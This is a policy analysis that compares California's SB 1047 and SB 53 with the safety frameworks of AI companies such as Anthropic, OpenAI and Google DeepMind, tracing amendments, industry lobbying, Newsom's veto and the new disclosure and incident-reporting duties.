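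OpenAI's revision of April 15, 2025 is the clearest case of a company loosening its framework in this period. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also narrowed what the framework covered. In October 2023, OpenAI had planned to track persuasion and autonomy alongside cybersecurity and weapons risks. The revision moved persuasion to other company policies and put long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks in a research category for dangers that did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

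Other parts of the revision were stricter. OpenAI promised separate reports on how well its safeguards worked, and said that models reaching its "Critical" threshold would need safeguards during development as well as before release. So "weakened" fairly describes the framework's scope and the clause about rivals, but not the whole document.

This conduct may mean that companies relaxed once the veto had removed the threat. The timing is consistent with this, since all three episodes took place before July 2025, when SB 53 acquired its framework requirement. But OpenAI's clause was explicitly about competitors, and competition would also explain why Google released a model before its safety report. Anthropic also fits the pattern less neatly. Its revised policy took effect 16 days after the veto, but Anthropic had probably drafted most of it while SB 1047 was still on Newsom's desk. Anthropic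 said the revision reflected lessons from the first year of use, and it kept the policy's central commitment on catastrophic risk.

### Seoul, Brussels and Washington as rival causes

The Seoul deadline explains the increase in frameworks in early 2025 better than anything that happened in California. Four of METR's twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic) had frameworks by July 2024. At least seven of the other eight must have announced theirs in 2025, and all eight except Nvidia were original Seoul signatories. The adopters also included Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, which had less reason to worry about a Californian bill than companies based in San Francisco. The British government also kept pressing developers by announcing a November 2024 conference in San Francisco, where they were to set out details of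 their frameworks before the Paris summit.

The Seoul pledge explains when companies produced their frameworks better than it explains why. A company might have signed because it shared the governments' concerns, because refusing would have looked bad, or because it hoped that a pledge would make laws less likely. Six of the original 16 signatories did not produce the kind of framework they had promised, so signing was evidently not enough to ensure that a company produced one.

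The European Union was a second source of pressure. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and drafting began that autumn on the Code of Practice, which tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the Act. Companies writing frameworks for the Paris summit therefore knew that European rules were coming, although the final Code was not published until July 2025, two days after Wiener's amendments. The Code is more specific than SB 53 on some points. METR's December edition quotes a measure that requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

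European law doesn't explain every case. Mistral, a French company clearly exposed to it, was still missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025. This is weaker evidence against the European explanation than it seems, because the Code relies mainly on companies submitting their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which they can do without publishing the full document.

Federal action plausibly influenced the earliest frameworks, but it does not explain the later ones well. The White House issued its promised executive order on October 30, 2023, after OpenAI had announced its framework but before it published the first version. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Companies still published their frameworks, which they would have had little reason to do if federal action had been their main concern.

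Given these dates, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have written their first frameworks to comply with SB 1047, and the companies that published in early 2025 could not have been complying with a duty in SB 53. But a publication date shows only when a company finished a document. The company may have decided to write it many months earlier, after private conversations with legislators or officials. Two documents can also appear in sequence because both draw on a third source, as SB 294 and Anthropic's policy both drew on ARC.

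The timing of a framework change can fit SB 53 and other explanations equally well. Google DeepMind revised its framework on September 22, 2025, nine days after the Legislature passed SB 53 and a week before Newsom signed it. The new version described more detailed risk assessments, including an explicit decision about whether the remaining risk was acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company might have made that change to prepare for SB 53, to prepare for the EU Code, which calls for the same kind of decision, or because it had used the previous version for seven months and found it too vague.

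## SB 1047's text and amendments compared with company frameworks

SB 1047 would have required large developers to write the kind of safety plan that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, and would have given them duties to the state that those companies had not taken on. The bill's wording is better evidence of influence than the dates are, because legislators amended it ten times and Anthropic put its requests for changes in writing.

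### The duties closest to company practice

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined "covered models" as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became responsible for the result if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. In a June 2024 analysis of the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. The bill was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

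SB 1047 was concerned with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

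Before training a covered model, a developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its testing procedure, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy, omitting only material such as trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

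This duty had the clearest equivalent in the frameworks of mid-2024. In its July letter to legislators, Anthropic called the protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. But the resemblance is more in their general design than in their wording. The leading frameworks are organised around thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while SB 1047's safety duties contain no capability thresholds and use the language of negligence law, such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". A developer could have met the bill's requirements with a document built around thresholds, but a court could have decided that those thresholds were too high.

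The bill also required cybersecurity protections, including against sophisticated attackers, before training began. The frameworks called for tighter security too, but tied the strongest measures to thresholds that a model might never reach.

Before releasing a model, the bill required developers to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and to take reasonable care over its safeguards. Such testing was central to the frameworks. The bill demanded more of developers' record-keeping than the frameworks did, requiring enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Developers also had to take reasonable care that any harm could be traced to the model responsible, which Anthropic's description of the frameworks did not include.

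SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Seoul pledge contained a similar promise, based on thresholds each company set for itself. Under the bill, however, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release, so the developer would not have had the final say.

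### The duties that went further

SB 1047 required developers to be able to stop a model's training and promptly turn off every copy under their control. The company frameworks had only a partial equivalent. Anthropic's original promise to pause development concerned what to build next, not the ability to turn off systems that were already running.

SB 1047's audit requirement also had a partial equivalent in company practice. OpenAI's first framework provided for outside audits of its test results, at intervals OpenAI would choose, and the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 before its release. The bill would have required developers to get an independent audit every year from 2026, covering all their safety duties under it, and to publish a redacted report. The public would have learned from these reports whether a company was keeping its promises as well as whether its tests were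 sound.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. For example, the theft of a model's weights or a serious failure of its controls would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The leading frameworks set no comparable deadline for telling a government.

The whistleblower provisions protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their employer was breaking the bill's safety rules. They also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk, even if no one had broken the law. OpenAI said its own policy protected employees' right to raise concerns, but a company policy is not a legal right that the state enforces.

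In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, alleged that Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the required approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. If his account is right, an internal approval rule failed and the public did not find out until much later.

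Companies faced no fines for breaking their own frameworks, but SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for violating the bill's safety duties, and up to 30% for repeat violations. These fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

### From predicting safety to taking reasonable care

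Wiener's early drafts exempted some large models from the protocol requirement. Under the draft of April 8, 2024, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A model could qualify, for example, if it would be no more capable than an existing model that clearly lacked such capabilities.

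A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, but escaped most of the other duties. Developers that could not make it had to write a protocol, prepare for a full shutdown and implement all "covered guidance". This included official standards and "testing procedures undertaken by developers of comparable models". The draft could have turned one company's voluntary practice into a duty for its competitors. It also shows that legislators were taking account of company practice by early April at the latest.

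Under their frameworks, companies test models that they have at least partly trained, whereas the early draft still asked developers to predict a model's capabilities before training it. Later in April, legislators replaced this determination with a "limited duty exemption", for which a developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not be hazardous. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, published a coalition letter that called this "largely a shift in terminology". The criticism was fair about timing, because developers still had to decide before training. By June legislators had also added the $100 million cost threshold and dropped a provision covering models that performed as well as those above the computing threshold.

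The Assembly's privacy committee then removed the exemption. Its staff agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that asking developers to assess a model before it was trained put them in an impossible position. The committee responded by requiring a protocol and a risk assessment for every covered model, rather than relaxing the bill. This brought the bill closer to the company frameworks, which also provide for testing each new generation of models.

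The committee also made outside audits compulsory and strengthened the ban on dangerous releases. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from such releases, and the staff, citing a dictionary, worried that this might only require developers to try to avoid them. The committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections soon after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly asked for them.

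In August, Wiener softened the bill. His amendments removed the perjury penalty, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The first standard required a developer to be able to give some assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The second requires it to behave as a sensible developer would in the same position. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, notes that existing negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care.

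From 2028, the June version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to get an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final bill brought the first audits forward to 2026 but no longer made release depend on them.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic sent its requests to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on July 23, 2024. It wanted to keep the bill's "safety core", which it described as requiring companies to have a protocol and be honest about it, and giving them an incentive to make it work. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to set standards for protocols and sue companies for large penalties before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that safety practices were still a matter of research, so the state might well require the wrong ones.

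Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write its own protocol, and before any catastrophe the state would mainly ensure that the company published it and was truthful about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

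The table compares the 15 changes in Anthropic's detailed list with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Make sure the bill does not block outside testing before release | Adopted, through an exception for "reasonable evaluation" |
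| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with a new agency | Adopted, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly adopted: most fines required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted: some of its powers passed to another state agency |
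| Expect less exact and repeatable testing procedures | Partly adopted: developers had to record repeatable tests when "reasonably possible" |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: the $10 million figure only |
| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage | Partly adopted: the bill no longer mentioned deletion, but did not provide for secure storage |
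| Remove customer checks by providers of computing power | Not adopted |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and broken protocols | Not adopted |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Not adopted |
| Exclude authorised military operations and the open-ended category of critical harm | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |

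This count fits Anthropic's August 21 letter to Newsom, in which the company described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, but some of them had other supporters. Anthropic wasn't alone in objecting to the perjury penalty, since more than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter warning that the bill could send developers to jail.

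The clause on protocol quality is the best evidence that a company influenced the text. Anthropic had asked that "the quality of the company's SSP" (its safety and security protocol) help determine whether a developer had exercised reasonable care. The final bill listed "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" first among the factors courts were to consider when judging reasonable care. Courts were also to consider whether the developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. The comparison with other companies resembles Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable when their protocols fell short of best practice.

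Lovely (2024) reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. As a compromise, the final bill barred the Attorney General from collecting the largest fines until there was harm or an imminent threat, but still let the Attorney General ask a court at any time to order a developer to comply.

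In its August letter, Anthropic listed this power among its remaining concerns. It also worried that state rules for auditors might become a way to control what went into protocols, and it repeated its objections to the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and the whistleblower rules. But it expected the burdens to be manageable if the state enforced the law sensibly.

The same letter also warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic therefore wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, and suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Its support for liability is some evidence that it wanted more than a law that copied its own policy. Liability would have cost Anthropic money if its own model caused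 a catastrophe, though it would also have put pressure on competitors with weaker protocols.

In August 2024, Anthropic called SB 1047's protocols "flexible policies" whose details were up to the companies. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, it described SB 1047 more harshly, criticising its "prescriptive technical mandates". The later criticism fits the early drafts better than the final bill, which required a shutdown capability and certain kinds of testing but largely left developers to decide how to provide them.

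### What OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to

OpenAI's main objection was that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier models. In its August letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks, and that states competing for scarce specialists would weaken those agencies. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It mentioned the safety and security protocols only as an example of a national security matter that the bill would hand to state officials.

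Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had objected to the enforcement roles of the Attorney General and the proposed Board of Frontier Models. But it had not argued that any of the safety duties was unworkable.

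OpenAI also didn't mention its Preparedness Framework in the letter, although it had published the framework eight months earlier. It instead cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, which it said reinforced its existing practices. A company that had adopted a framework mainly to forestall a law would probably have cited it at this stage. The omission is only modest evidence against that motive, because OpenAI's argument was about federal authority and it may have thought federal commitments were more relevant.

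Google's objections were more about business. According to The Markup, Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop and deploy AI. Google DeepMind had published its own framework by then, so Google had largely accepted the bill's central duty in practice. Its opposition is consistent with using the framework to forestall regulation, but also with accepting written safety plans and disliking the bill's liability and audit provisions.

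Meta's criticism was more specific. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a June letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Sherman wrote that the safety tests the bill called for had no established benchmarks. Anthropic also thought the science was immature, but concluded that companies should write their own protocols and face liability if they failed. Meta, which did not yet have a framework, was less clear about which version of the bill it could accept. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but that the bill was very hard to fix.

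Meta also objected on behalf of open-source development. It releases the weights of its Llama models, which lets other people modify them, and it feared the bill would make developers responsible for what those people did. Legislators partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But under the final bill, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over versions that others had fine-tuned for $10 million or less.

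Meta's concern had some technical support. In June, the Assembly committee's staff noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model even after others had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of its original computing power. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 training examples could start to change a model's behaviour. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. The later change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made the duty easier to meet, but before releasing Llama, Meta would still have had to consider how strangers might modify it. Companies that keep a model on their own servers have less need to address this problem in their frameworks.

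Other opponents were unimpressed by the August changes. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought they might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. In a letter published by CCIA, a coalition objected that the definition of critical harm could still include automated phishing campaigns. That reading was strained, because the final text's cyberattack provision covered only attacks that hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other attacks could count only under the open-ended category of comparable harms.

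### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted a law that was based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing and that could adapt as the technology changed.

Newsom supported requiring developers to write a safety protocol, and none of his reasons for the veto concerned that requirement. He called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, so he was not arguing that voluntary promises were enough. He also rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

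His complaint that SB 1047 ignored how models are used would also apply to the company frameworks, which set rules for a whole model based on what it can do, whether a customer uses it to run a power station or draft routine letters. His complaint about size applies less to the frameworks, because they base their strongest protections on test results. But companies apply them mainly to their most capable models, so small specialised models from other developers could fall outside them, as they would have fallen outside SB 1047.

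Newsom's argument about model size closely resembled one that industry had made in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce as saying that "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks". Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He may have taken the point from the coalition, but it was a common criticism of computing thresholds.

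It is also unclear how much the size threshold mattered to Newsom, since he signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 figure. The threshold may have bothered him less because SB 53 attached lighter duties to it, or he may have had political reasons that he left out of his veto message. Eight California members of Congress had publicly urged him to veto SB 1047, and several of the state's most important companies opposed it.

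### Influence in both directions

Company influence is clearest in the August amendments, for which the record includes a written request, a matching change and Wiener's statement that he had taken Anthropic's views into account. The original idea of a protocol is harder to trace to companies. The April draft already defined a safety and security protocol in almost the same words as the final bill, so Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul pledge, which came in May, cannot have been the source. The drafters had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but also to the ideas of the Alignment Research Center, which had advised Wiener on his 2023 outline bill and helped inspire Anthropic's policy. Wiener's office had also been listening to people in the technology industry since autumn 2023, mostly without leaving a public record.

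Much of the bill's other wording had identifiable sources outside the companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The committee helped write the bill's definition of artificial intelligence by combining language from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, with international definitions. "Reasonable care" came from negligence law. The presence of any of these terms in both SB 1047 and a company's framework does not show that one copied the other.

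There is less evidence that the bill influenced the frameworks of mid-2024. The best evidence would be a company adopting one of the bill's more unusual requirements, such as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports or a published annual audit of its compliance. Anthropic instead asked legislators to relax the deadline and worried about how the audits would work. This fits template-setting, in which a company wants the law to follow its own practice, better than anticipatory compliance. But the bill could have influenced companies in ways the documents do not show, such as by giving their safety staff a stronger argument for more money or attention.

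If Newsom had signed the bill, the frameworks would have continued to influence the law. Developers would have had to consider industry best practices, and courts could have compared each company's protocol with its competitors'. One company's stronger protocol would have made weaker ones harder to defend. These comparisons could also have protected the whole industry if every protocol was equally weak, although courts could still have found that no company had taken reasonable care.

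## SB 53's text compared with what companies already did

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but omits SB 1047's reasonable-care test. By September 2025 the leading companies' frameworks already covered most of the subjects the law lists, so it changed the legal force of these documents more than their content. It also created duties to report to the state, which had little precedent in company practice.

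### How the framework duty works

The statute, archived by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The law sets no standard for what the developer says about them. For example, a developer must describe how it defines its danger thresholds, but it can set them at any level and choose its own tests. In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had given a similar description in July, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), saying that companies would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them".

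SB 53 is hardest on companies that make specific promises in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. For example, the law does not require a company to promise that outside experts will test every new frontier model for biological risks before release. But if a company's framework includes that promise, releasing a model without the test breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the framework had promised outside testing only "where appropriate", the same release would probably be legal.

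A company can also withdraw a promise in its framework without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define what counts as a good reason. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety from the published version, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted plans, but SB 53 gives officials no such right, as San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, pointed out.

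The same outlet counted five Bay Area companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, but the law applies to them only if they have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with less revenue do not need a framework, but they must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

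### The ten subjects

The table compares SB 53's list with the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had when Newsom signed the bill. "Common practice" means all or nearly all of the seven addressed the subject. "Practised by some" means only some addressed it in any detail, or most left themselves free to decide case by case.

| Subject in SB 53 | Status in September 2025 | What the frameworks contained |
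|---|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Practised by some | Mainly references to security standards |
| Defining and assessing danger thresholds | Common practice | Thresholds in all seven |
| Applying safeguards based on test results | Common practice | Stronger protections for more dangerous models |
| Reviewing tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Common practice for release; practised by some for internal use | Review by senior staff, usually before release |
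| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Practised by some | Outside experts, mostly at the company's discretion |
| Revisiting and updating the framework | Common practice | Plans for revision, though few precise triggers |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Common practice | Security measures, often stricter above a threshold |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Practised by some | Response plans of varying detail |
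| Internal governance | Common practice | Named officials, committees or senior decision-makers |
| Managing risks from internal use | Practised by some | Rules for certain models or uses |

None of the ten subjects was entirely new to the industry, but companies treated the same subject very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI defined their thresholds mainly by what a model could help someone do, such as produce a biological weapon. xAI set numerical targets on particular tests, including a limit on how often its model could answer dangerous questions. SB 53 allows either approach. It also requires each company to explain which changes to a model are large enough to require a new public report. Anthropic already had a rule to repeat its full tests in certain cases, such as after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, but most companies were less precise.

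Company practice was changing fastest on internal use. A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and a framework that applies only at release would miss any danger in that period. OpenAI's framework covered some powerful AI agents that it used only internally. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments in September 2025, two months after Wiener's bill first covered internal use, though the European Code may again have been the reason.

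SB 53 also omits the commitment to halt development under certain conditions that the Seoul pledge and most company frameworks had included. None of the law's ten subjects requires a developer to say when it would stop training a model. The nearest requirement is that a developer describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively. A company could therefore remove a promise to pause development, publish its reasons and still cover all ten subjects in its framework.

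### The other duties

SB 53's remaining duties differ more from what companies were already doing, especially where the state receives the information.

| Duty | Status in September 2025 | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Common practice, unevenly followed | A deadline and required contents |
| Send OES summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | New | Reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
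| Report critical safety incidents | New | 15 days to tell OES; 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Justify material changes to the framework | Practised by some | A 30-day deadline |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | New as a specific duty | A penalty, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
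| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Practised by some | Monthly updates to the person who complained and quarterly reports to directors |

The transparency report closely follows the model cards, or system cards, that developers already published, and SB 53 allows a company to meet the requirement by including the information in one of these documents. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. The Assembly committee noted that existing cards varied widely in detail, which could make some models look safer than they were. The timing of cards also varied. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card until August. SB 53 requires developers to publish the report no later than the model's release.

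The summaries are due quarterly unless a developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells OES in writing. Even with that flexibility, they are a considerable change. Anthropic had promised to notify the United States government if a model needed stronger protections, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform authorities about certain serious risks. Neither company had promised to send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from models it was using internally.

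Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already let employees raise concerns anonymously. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide a channel for this, but only for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may open the channel to all employees, but the law doesn't require them to.

### New content and new legal force

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI mainly had to fill gaps in an existing document to write the framework SB 53 requires. The law changed the framework's legal force more than its content. If either company had broken its framework before 2026, it might have faced criticism or a claim under general laws against deceptive business practices. Under SB 53, breaking the framework is itself a violation, even if the company never misled anyone and no one was hurt.

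SB 53 also helps whistleblowers by making it a legal duty for developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) noted that a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. An employee who reported such a release might therefore have had no protection. California's general whistleblower law should now protect employees who report a breach, including those outside the safety teams, and SB 53 expressly preserves their rights under that law.

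How much SB 53 added to existing practice varied by company. A developer that had a short framework and didn't regularly publish model cards had to do much more than one that already had a detailed framework and published detailed model cards. The reporting duties were new to all of them. SB 53 therefore made companies more alike in the subjects they covered, but left them free to differ in how much they promised.

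### From the working group to Wiener's July bill

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of Newsom's expert group, recommended more transparency in five areas: how developers acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, their testing before release and the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues also called for whistleblower protections, reports of harmful incidents and independent assessment of risk. They did not support or oppose any particular bill.

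The group acknowledged that many companies had published frameworks with danger thresholds, but wrote that it was too early to know whether the companies would follow them. It argued that competition might discourage them from doing so, and that government should create incentives for developers to "create and follow through on stated safety practices". SB 53 creates such an incentive directly by requiring compliance with a framework. The group also expected disclosure to cost companies fairly little, because they already produced much of the information for their own use.

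The group also used company disclosures to support its case that the risks were growing. It cited OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It also cited Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks. Results that the companies had published under their own policies thus became evidence for a law.

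SB 53's disclosure requirements only partly matched the areas in which companies were already most open. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on transparency. The average scores were 47% for risks, 31% for safeguards, 32% for data sources and 15% for the effects of models in use. SB 53 requires disclosure about risks and safeguards but not about data sources or most effects on society. California had already passed a separate law on training data, and SB 53 was concerned with catastrophic risk. These two facts explain the choice better than companies' existing practice does.

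Wiener added the framework requirement on July 8, three weeks after the report came out. His press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, linked to the Seoul commitments as the voluntary promises that the bill would codify. The July bill still used SB 1047's term "safety and security protocol" but did not bring back that bill's liability for harm. Wiener ended one social media message about the amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The most contested part of SB 1047 was therefore gone before legislators began weakening the new bill in late August.

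The July 8 version listed nine subjects for the protocol, but not thresholds. On July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added them, with Wiener's agreement. Its staff called thresholds "ubiquitous throughout the foundation model ecosystem" and quoted the statements by Google and OpenAI that the working group had cited. This is the clearest case of company practice changing SB 53's text, since SB 1047 had no such thresholds.

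The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. Its staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law. The working group, however, had advised against general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, because a small company could build a dangerous model.

Other July amendments went further than companies wanted. The committee added requirements for yearly independent audits from 2030 and for a report to the Attorney General whenever a model first crossed one of its developer's danger thresholds. Developers would also have had to say whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled, though unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to be able to.

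### What legislators cut by September

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) reports that the Assembly amended the bill again on September 2 and 5. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares some of the main cuts with what companies were already doing.

| Provision in July | Final law | Existing company practice |
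|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits | Rare; Anthropic planned a roughly yearly outside review of its procedures |
| Whistleblower protection for all employees and for contractors | New protections only for employees responsible for critical safety risks | No equivalent legal right |
| Public release of internal-use risk assessments | Confidential summaries to OES | Not common practice |
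| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum of $1 million | No equivalent |
| Report to the state when a model first crosses a danger threshold | No separate report | Some companies announced it publicly |
| Details of outside testers' access and independence | Only the extent of their involvement | Practised by some |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Summary of risk assessments and results | Practised by some |
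| Statement of whether outsiders could reproduce the tests | Removed | Not common practice |
| Statement of whether the developer could shut down its models | Removed | Not common practice |

Most of the cuts removed things that companies were not already doing or that only a law could provide. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published at least some of their reasons for releasing models, and some companies had announced when a model crossed a threshold or might have done so. Removing the threshold report also had a limited effect, because a large developer must still publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The state would lose early notice mainly about models that the company had not yet released.

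Legislators also kept some of the duties that were newest to companies, including incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments sent to OES, which suggests they wanted to do more than copy existing practice. But they made both duties easier to accept by keeping the assessments confidential and requiring companies to report a theft of model weights as such only if it led to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards.

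The audits were the biggest loss for supporters of independent checks. Auditors would have examined whether a company was following its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. In July, committee staff compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that enforcement without audits was more "trust" than "verify", because the state would depend heavily on whistleblowers and incident reports.

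People who commented on the working group's draft had warned that the field had few evaluators and no settled standards, which is why the committee had delayed the audits until 2030. But that delay weakens the case for removing them, because the industry would have had more than four years to prepare. Their removal is consistent with company practice having served as the template for the law. It could also have a simpler explanation, that legislators gave up a distant requirement to secure the votes or the governor's signature.

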